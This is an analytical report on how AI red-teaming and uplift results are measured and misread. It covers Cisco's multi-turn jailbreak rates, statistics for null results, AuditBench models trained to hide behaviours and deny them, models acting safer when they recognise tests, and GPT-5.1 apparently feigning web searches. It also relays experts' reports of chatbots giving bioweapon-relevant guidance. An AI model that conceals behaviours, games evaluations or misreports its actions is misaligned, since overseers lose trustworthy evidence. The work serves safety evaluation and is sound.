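A judge can also score every response correctly and still produce a meaningless success rate if the requests aren't harmful. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. The models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak, and more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, such as one in the adult content category that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

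They compared each of the ten requests in the political category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They decided that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. Many of the requests began with "Can you" and could be read as asking whether the model was able to do something. Llama 3 replied to one of these by asking for more details. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as evidence that the models were ignoring OpenAI's ban on political activities. Many of the responses counted as successes were probably acceptable answers to requests that were themselves acceptable.

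This is easy to check. Before the attacks begin, someone who knows the policy can read each request and judge whether a full answer would be a problem. A high success rate without any jailbreak is a good reason to check again.

The opposite problem is an answer that fulfills a harmful request but wouldn't help anyone do harm. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance (the model did what it was asked) from harmful consequence (its answer could plausibly cause harm). In one of their examples, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a Tesla that runs on pizza. The model complied, and a judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count the attack as a success, but the story would deceive hardly anyone.

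Their own labelling rule depended on the request. A fake news answer counted only if it could plausibly do harm, while an answer about weapons or hacking counted if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work. This rule is reasonable for testing whether a model refuses when it should, but poor for estimating how much a novice could achieve. A judge that checked only for compliance would have given full credit to the mostly wrong science answers that one jailbreak drew from Claude Opus 4, described in the previous section.

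Expertise in one subject may not carry over to another. Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience could tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. General-purpose judges, human or automated, will therefore probably score confident but wrong answers about biology too highly.

Researchers often don't make these decisions themselves. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, published by mid-2025, and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or used whatever standard the scoring model applied. The review covered only academic papers that describe their work as red teaming, so company reports may be better or worse.

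Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harm, check the judge against a small set of human labels, and publish the judge's instructions, model version and pass mark. They also suggest reporting comparisons under more than one judge. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack. These steps cost little compared with running the attacks.

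### What Cisco's 88% means

In July 2026, The Next Web combined two separate pieces of work by the networking and security company Cisco in an article headlined *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The headline was followed by the statement that attack success rates "hit 88%". A reader could easily conclude that leading chatbots answer 88% of questions about biological weapons if the user is persistent.

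In a demonstration for The Wall Street Journal, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering around the models' restrictions. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes the same investigation but gives no success rate. The demonstration is evidence that the safeguards could fail, but it doesn't show how often they do. Both articles also say that experts found some biological information from ChatGPT "dangerously accurate", but those experts were describing conversations with real users. They weren't assessing the answers that Cisco obtained.

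The 88% comes from a report that Cisco had published two months earlier. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, counting xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice because they ran it with and without its reasoning mode. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, or about 466 per model. These are some of the results:

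| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The 88% is therefore the result for one model in one configuration, and that model wasn't among the three chatbots in the demonstration. It also covers every kind of harm in the test. The categories that Conley and Chang discuss include murder, bomb threats, branded content, and getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. Most categories had only five attacks per model, so a model's rate in one of them could only be a multiple of 20%. Conley and Chang warn against treating these rates as precise. A test designed this way couldn't have produced a reliable biological weapons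 rate for any one model.

Cisco's rate also measures the share of attacks that succeed, rather than the share of goals achieved. If an attacker tried five approaches to every goal and exactly one worked for each goal, Cisco's method would give 20%, while counting goals achieved would give 100%. Cisco's figures therefore shouldn't be compared with rates from papers that count goals.

The choice of attacks also affects the results. Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates to make the test demanding. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, and Conley and Chang say that the results don't estimate how often such failures happen in the world. They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may add. All the models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

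The biggest gap is that readers have no judging error rates for any of the models. Conley and Chang took the verdicts from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. They say that the mix of human and automated judging, and how far the judges agreed, are outside the scope of their report. If the judge wrongly counted 10% of failed attacks as successes, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still score 10%, close to the 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight of the 15 models scored between 8% and 16%, and their order could easily change with a different judge. Judging errors are much less likely to explain the difference between 8% and 88%.

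Cisco's main argument is that single-prompt tests are misleading. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research and a co-author of the report, says that real attackers won't stop at the first refusal. That is surely right, and the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4 is consistent with it. But the report doesn't establish that the single-prompt and multi-turn tests pursued the same goals with equally strong attacks, and the results for the Amazon models suggest that they didn't. An attacker with several turns can always begin with the best single prompt, so extra turns should never make success less likely. Yet the success rate against Nova Lite fell from 64% with single prompts to 29% with multiple turns. Something other than the number of turns must therefore explain some of the difference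 between the two rates, whether the rate rose or fell.

The comparison between the two versions of Grok is better evidence, because Conley and Chang ran the same evaluation on both. Turning on the reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, a drop of 45 percentage points. Judging errors might explain part of that drop, but probably not most of it. Developers seldom publish this kind of information, though it would help anyone choosing how to set up a model.

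Cisco also sells AI Defense, a product that tests models for vulnerabilities and adds protections around them, so it benefits commercially if customers believe models are unsafe without such protections. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the report includes some low rates and a frank list of limitations. But it is a good reason to want the details of the judging, which an outsider would need to check the results.

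A success rate also doesn't measure the cost of an attack, which Microsoft's red team wants defenders to raise. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak a model reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and found that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier to relate to a threat model than a percentage, because a team can ask whether its imagined attacker has $14,000. But the estimate depends on a judge and on which attacks the testers tried.

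## What can be concluded when no attack succeeds

When no attack in a test succeeds, the measured attack success rate is 0%, but this alone does not show that the system never fails. The testers may have stopped too soon or been unable to break even a weak system.

### How high the failure rate could still be

Suppose a tester sends *n* requests that are independent of one another, and each has the same chance *p* of getting a harmful answer. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the *p* that would produce one only 5% of the time:

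$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n independent trials fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a medical journal in 1983. The AdvBench collection has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, its failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

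The 0.57% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. The 95% means that this method gives a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 0.57%, because that probability depends partly on how safe the model seemed before the test.

Another approach is to assume a true failure rate and calculate how likely a test is to find no failures. The table gives these probabilities.

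| True failure rate | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass a 520-request test about 95% of the time, but it would still give about 100 harmful answers in a million requests.

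### Common failures and very rare ones

These figures come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint published in July by the lab of APIsec, a security company. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old. The preprint's main contribution is to work out which claims a fixed set of test requests can support. Kaur argues that such tests are quite good evidence about common failures but almost useless for very rare ones, so it is a mistake to trust all of them or to dismiss all of them.

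The argument compares two possible failure rates for the model, one worrying and the other half as high. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the chances of a clean result on 520 requests are about 0.5% and 7.4%. A clean result is then about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which makes it strong evidence for that rate. At 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59.4% and 77.1%, a ratio of only 1.3. At 0.01% and 0.005%, the chances are almost equal, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish the two rates.

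A tester can calculate in advance how many requests a test needs to distinguish between two possible failure rates. If the lower rate is half the higher one, a test in which no attack succeeds makes the lower rate ten times more plausible relative to the higher one after 458 requests when the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many requests.

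Kaur assumes that testers can't manage more than 100,000 roughly independent requests. Below a failure rate of about 0.0014%, even a test of that size with no failures wouldn't double the relative plausibility of the lower rate. A developer with enough computing power could send far more requests, but it would be hard to write that many that really differed from one another, and a higher limit would only move the problem to rarer failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe larger-scale work at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They similarly conclude that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time.

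How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator should want the evidence to shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100 before approving the release. That takes 915 requests without a failure if the worrying failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

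Nobody knows where help with biological weapons falls on this scale, and Kaur doesn't claim to. If the failures are very rare, finding none in a few hundred requests is almost no evidence that they don't happen.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more data. Suppose the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%. With 520 requests to each model, a standard statistical test would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, testers would need about 3,700 requests to each model.

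### Why one failure can also favour the safer hypothesis

When the failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, finding either no failures or one failure in 520 requests favours the lower rate. Kaur finds that the clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure.

In 520 requests, testers should expect an average of 5.2 failures if the model's failure rate is 1%, and 2.6 if it is 0.5%. The chance of seeing exactly one failure is about 2.8% at the 1% rate and 19.3% at the 0.5% rate, so that result is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate.

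When failures are rarer, seeing one failure favours the higher rate instead of the lower one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, testers should expect about 0.5 and 0.25 failures respectively, and seeing one favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5. For a test of this size, this holds when the higher rate is below about 0.27%.

"Safer" here means only that the failure rate is closer to 0.5% than to 1%. One confirmed failure still proves that the model can fail, no matter how many other tests find no failure. If the failure is a universal jailbreak for help with biological weapons, the developer should fix it whatever the average rate is.

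### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

All these calculations assume that somebody wrote the requests in advance. Red teamers usually adapt, so a tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. For this kind of testing, Kaur treats the whole campaign as the trial, and warns that evaluators who misuse the formulas in their own favour will most likely do it by counting individual messages. The hundreds of thousands of requests in Anthropic's bounty tests of its classifiers represent far fewer independent trials. A second trial means starting again with a different tester, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and carrying nothing over from the first.

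When each campaign counts as one trial, the number of trials is usually very small. If five independent campaigns all fail, the upper limit on the share of such campaigns that would succeed is 45%, at 95% confidence. After one failed campaign, the limit is 95%. These figures use the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials.

A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the same campaign would probably have broken an unsafe model. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe model and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks a safe one. The evidence from one failed campaign, measured in bits, is:

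$$\log_2\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)$$

Each bit doubles the odds that the model is safe. The table compares two procedures, using success rates Kaur invented as an illustration. The last two rows assume the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking an unsafe model | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of breaking a safe model | 10% | 85% |
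| Evidence from one failed campaign | 3.17 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Chance the model is unsafe after one failed campaign | 10% | 40% |
| Chance the model is unsafe after five failed campaigns | Under 0.01% | About 12% |

One failed campaign with procedure A provides more evidence than five with procedure B. It provides about as much as 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed set of prompts when the rates of harmful answers being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the organisers report only that their method breaks 90% of unsafe models, readers can't tell which procedure they used.

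"Safe" in this table means safe enough for the threat model, such as a system that would stop a novice working alone but not a team of experts with inside knowledge. If it meant unbreakable, *q*₀ would be zero. A failed attack by a very strong team can be informative even though such a team also breaks safe systems. A failure by procedure B is weaker evidence because the procedure also fails against one unsafe model in ten. If a team broke 99.9% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a single failure would be 150 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, which is more than 7 bits of evidence. The result is therefore very sensitive to *q*₁, and nobody could distinguish 99% from 99.9% with a handful of campaigns.

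### Positive controls

Testers need a positive control, a model they already know to be breakable, to estimate *q*₁. If they attack the control with the same methods and fail, their failure against the real target is very weak evidence that the target is secure. Kaur says that developers routinely build models that would serve as controls but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against those models.

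As a control, the unguarded version of the model that CSET recommends including is a good check that the requests are harmful and that the judge recognises a harmful answer. But it is so easy to break that it can't show whether the testers could defeat serious safeguards. A control for that purpose should be about as hard to break as the weakest system the developer would refuse to release. An older version of the safeguards might work if another team took several hours to find a jailbreak and the current testers don't know what it was.

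A related kind of testing, in which an auditor looks for hidden behaviour instead of a jailbreak, provides a good example of controls. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool.

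Suppose an auditor with the lower success rate, known never to raise a false alarm, finds nothing in a new model. Such an auditor misses a hidden behaviour 64.5% of the time, so its clean report would reduce a 50% suspicion only to about 39%. Without the controls, a reader might have found the report reassuring.

The success rate also depended on what the investigator was looking for. With ordinary chat, it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With the best tool, the success rate was over 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A team that used only the easy models as controls would greatly overestimate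 its chance of finding a problem in a difficult one.

Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because testers would need a model they know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit where there is no good estimate. This is cautious because a higher *q*₀ makes a failed campaign weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

Testers also need harmless requests, to catch a system that refuses everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examined encoded requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, four very different models scored within 0.08 of one another on the harmful requests, but their scores on the harmless ones covered two-thirds of the scale. Some of the models were apparently reacting to the encoding rather than to what the request asked for. Publishing only the results on harmful requests would make these models look about equally good at recognising danger.

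### Related prompts and missed failures

Test collections often contain many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with a design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average number of requests in a family, and *ρ* is how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose 520 requests come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample is then about 274, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. With families of 25, the effective sample falls to about 153 and the limit rises to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this substitution as an approximation and recommends that published results use a model that includes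 the correlation directly.

A test that samples several responses to each prompt can leave the share of bad responses unknown. In 2023, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had drawn at least one response from Claude 2 that was worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were bad. As Kaur points out, readers can estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of responses that are bad. That share is closer to what users would experience, since they receive individual responses.

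The upper limit also holds only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the limit becomes about 3/(*ns*). In the previous section, the HarmBench classifier caught about 38% of Llama 3's failures (*s* = 0.38). If it found no failures among 520 answers, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

Even a correct limit applies only to requests similar to those in the test, and AdvBench's requests don't look much like what most people type into a chatbot.

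### When a model recognises the test

A model might behave better when its input looks like a test, just as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. AISI calls this a key issue for model evaluations in general.

Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from several standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to account for most of its judgements. These evaluations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and deceptive behaviour, so the figures may not apply to a skilled jailbreaker's conversation. The second copy was also asked directly, so its answers don't show that the first copy was considering the question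 as it worked.

Models sometimes mention unprompted in their written reasoning that they may be being tested. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, by the company Goodfire and AISI, found that newer downloadable models do this more often and that it makes them look safer, according to a summary in *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that somebody was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that somebody was testing its safety. In both cases it refused more often than when its reasoning didn't mention a test. This is a correlation, though, and the requests that make a model suspect a test may also be the ones it would refuse anyway.

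Researchers have altered a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves well in tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more and less often mentioned that it was being tested. The obvious interpretation is that it had been behaving well partly because it recognised the test.

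However, suppressing those features might also have weakened the model's good behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in QwQ-32B, a downloadable model. They identified neurons, individual units inside the model, that were unusually active or inactive when it wrote that it was being tested. Holding those neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated such statements and also reduced refusals. Refusals fell even when the model hadn't originally mentioned a test.

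Feng and colleagues then estimated what caused the fall. The loss of the written statements explained only 4% to 10% of it, and possibly none. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, which doesn't depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. The remaining 39% to 47% could be due to awareness that the model didn't express, or to other internal changes. A developer that suppresses test awareness and sees more harmful answers therefore can't assume that users will see the same rate, because the suppression may have partly disabled the model's ability to refuse. The result comes from one model, and the proportions may differ in others.

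Test recognition affects the statistics as well as the measured rate. If a model infers that it is being tested and then answers cautiously throughout, all its answers depend on that one inference, so ten thousand clean answers could be little better as evidence than ten. Test recognition also complicates the use of positive controls, because testers may break a control that doesn't react to tests and then fail against a target that does. Kaur notes that *q*₁ would then be too high, and the null result would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

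Models' ability to recognise tests is probably a less serious problem for jailbreak tests than for tests of how a model behaves when left alone. A real attacker also sends suspicious messages, so a model that becomes cautious when it sees them may resist the attacker as well. Testers can make their conversations more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that simulates real deployment for its evaluations of models' behaviour. Testers can also check the model's written reasoning for references to a test, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

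### How long a clean result lasts

A null result applies to one version of a system and to the attacks known at the time. CSET says that results may change when the developer alters the model or its safeguards, or when the red team's members change, so anyone tracking changes has to repeat the exercise regularly. Developers can cheaply rerun a fixed set of requests after every update, but an expert campaign is expensive to repeat, so they may be tempted to keep citing the old one.

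A result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. For example, once AISI had an automated jailbreaking technique, earlier failures to break the best-defended systems became much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do to them. A published null result should therefore include the test dates, the exact system version, and the kinds of change that would trigger a new test.

### What a report of a null result should state

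Developers have often left out the basic numbers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for prompts that were related to each other. More recent system cards may include more of this information.

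Williams and colleagues show how a developer can report a null result more carefully. They predicted in advance that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic, and an audit after release found none. They also had a form of positive control. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, had used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, and their method would have caught this before release. They call this limited evidence that the method is sensitive, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. Still, readers know how common a problem had to be to count against the prediction, and they have some reason to think the method could have found it.

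The table sets out what to report, with invented results for a fixed set of requests and for a series of campaigns.

| What to state | Fixed set of requests | Adaptive campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | Novice wanting help with a known pathogen | The same |
| What counts as one trial | One request, with one answer | One 40-hour campaign by a separate team |
| Trials and failures | 520 trials, no failures | 6 trials, no failures |
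| Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) | 0.57% if the requests are independent, roughly 1.1% after allowing for families of ten | 39% of such campaigns |
| Positive control | The unguarded model gave harmful answers to 498 requests, and the judge caught 480 | The same teams broke last year's safeguards in 5 of 6 campaigns |
| Harmless requests refused | 14 of 1,000 biology questions | The same |
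| Signs that the model recognised the test | Mentioned in its reasoning on 61 requests | Mentioned in 2 campaigns |
| Version and dates | Exact model and safeguards, 1–5 June | The same version, 1–30 June |

The organiser should decide before the test starts how large a problem it wants to detect, so that nobody can adjust the target to fit the result. It should also report every campaign, including abandoned ones, because leaving out successful attacks would make any system look secure.

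If the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, Kaur recommends saying so and naming the other evidence the developer is relying on. For example, a company could truthfully report that none of 520 requests got a harmful answer, that the model could still fail on several thousand of every million similar requests, and that it decided to release the model mainly because of something else, such as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

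## From a dangerous answer to real-world misuse

When an attack succeeds, the red team has a dangerous answer, but nobody has been harmed. Harm requires somebody outside the test who wants to cause it and gets past the safeguards. The help they get has to be accurate, and they have to be able to act on it. Even then, somebody may stop them. If they do cause harm, the AI system made a difference only if they couldn't have done it without the system's help.

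### The steps after a successful jailbreak

| Step | Where evidence about it can come from |
|---|---|
| Someone wants to cause the harm | Police and intelligence work, developers' records of use |
| They find a way past the safeguards | Red teaming |
| They get accurate help | Red teaming with expert graders |
| They can act on it | Laboratory trials, records of real projects |
| They couldn't have managed otherwise | Trials with a comparison group |
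| Nobody stops them | Records of bans, arrests and refused purchases |

Red teamers usually stop once they have an answer that a judge considers accurate, so they learn little about what would happen next. In the invented weapons example in the first section, one harmful response in a thousand caused extra harm. Here is one way to arrive at that figure, again with invented numbers. Suppose half of the harmful responses are accurate enough to use, 2% of the attackers who get one can act on it, 20% of those couldn't have managed otherwise, and half of the remaining attackers escape detection:

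$$0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.001$$

If a better model gave instructions easy enough for 10% of attackers to act on, the result would be five times as high.

The steps also depend on one another, because people skilled enough to act on good advice, such as trained virologists, may not need it. Beginners may need the advice but be unable to use it. Much of the extra risk could come from people between these extremes, such as a biologist who lacks one particular skill.

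Little is known about how many people want to carry out biological attacks. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) mentions a few dozen fairly small ones around the world since 1970. AI help would change little if the number is low because few people want to attack this way, but possibly a lot if it is low because few are able to.

### Measuring uplift

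Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticise red teaming for ending as soon as harmful content appears. They also object that red-team reports rarely include a baseline, such as what a motivated person could do with a search engine. Without one, readers can't tell how much the model adds. They want evaluators to ask how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, and they propose measuring this with a ratio:

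$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the AI system}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

If 10% of people complete a task without the system and 20% complete it with the system, *U* is 2. If the system makes no difference, *U* is 1. The people without the system should still have web search and other ordinary tools, because taking these away would make the system look more useful than it is.

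Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI system on its own. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person may just be passing on its output, and the attacker's skill would matter less.

If nobody can do the task without AI, the denominator of *U* is zero and the ratio is infinite. The framework treats this as a warning that the system has given people an entirely new ability. But in a small experiment, one lucky success in the AI group and none in the other would produce the same warning. The ratio also doesn't show the scale of the problem, since a rise from one success in 10,000 to five in 10,000 gives the same *U* as a rise from 10% to 50%. Estimating expected harm therefore requires both success rates, not just the ratio.

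Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safe proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers check that performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before they rely on the proxy. Their example of an acceptable standard is that the proxy explains more than 25% of the variation in new data, which could still leave almost three-quarters unexplained. Researchers can only check these predictions against other safe tasks, so they still have to assume that the proxy resembles the dangerous task.

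Missing a real danger can be much worse than raising a false alarm, so the framework calls for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would be a safety concern. Its example of such an increase, *U* = 5, seems high for mass-casualty weapons, where even a doubling could matter a great deal. A small study can easily miss a worrying increase, so researchers who find no significant difference should also check whether their data rule one out.

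This position paper reports no new experiments. It argues that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked proper comparison groups or used inconsistent methods.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, avoided several of these problems. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

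Participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing samples didn't know which group each one came from.

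Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. This gives a *U* of about 0.8, but so few people succeeded that the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making people much less successful or more than twice as successful.

Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

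The planned analysis had too few successes to show much, so the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make someone about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Because they chose this analysis afterwards, it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis with the same result.

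The models had done very well on written biology tests. The New York Times reported that in one earlier study, ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. But an expert who writes a precise question and recognises a wrong answer can get more help from a model than a novice can. In the trial, models often gave wrong information when participants were assembling DNA. The AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but chose the right ones at about the same rate.

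Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why the result doesn't settle the risk from later models

The trial was too small to detect a modest increase in success. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but hardly anyone in either group did. At the internet group's actual success rate, a standard approximation suggests that a trial would need about 530 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling, but only about 53 to detect a fivefold increase. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a fivefold increase on these tasks with these models, but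 not against a doubling.

The models also dated from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that tests clearly showed Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

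Other features of the trial could have made AI's effect look larger or smaller than it would be for a real attacker. The developers' safety classifiers were off, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants avoided several obstacles that a criminal would face. But they had only four hours of training in using language models and couldn't study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could spend much longer learning to use the models, and might also have specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

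Higher scores on biology tests don't prove that later models are dangerous either. The models in this trial already had impressive scores, but using them led to no clear improvement in the laboratory. This is also a problem for Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers could predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. To test such predictions, researchers would need trials of several generations of models, and each trial can take months.

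The trial provides even less evidence about experts. Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, described earlier, involved expert teams and a much newer model. But graders had to estimate the time the model saved by judging how long the work would have taken without it.

Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, funded the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, which makes it harder to choose a more favorable one later.

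### What experts obtained, and what the companies replied

In April 2026, The New York Times described more than a dozen conversations in which experts got alarming answers from chatbots. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had tested an unreleased model for a company he can't name. The chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it on a public transport system. Relman said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company later added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient.

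Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got Gemini to rank diseases by the damage they could do to livestock industries. Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin that would sterilise rodents, and he thought a biologist could adapt the toxin to people fairly easily. ChatGPT first refused to model how biological material would spread through the air, then modelled how pollen would spread over a large city. Esvelt sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, but he often asked as a version of himself.

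Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. He said they weren't entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

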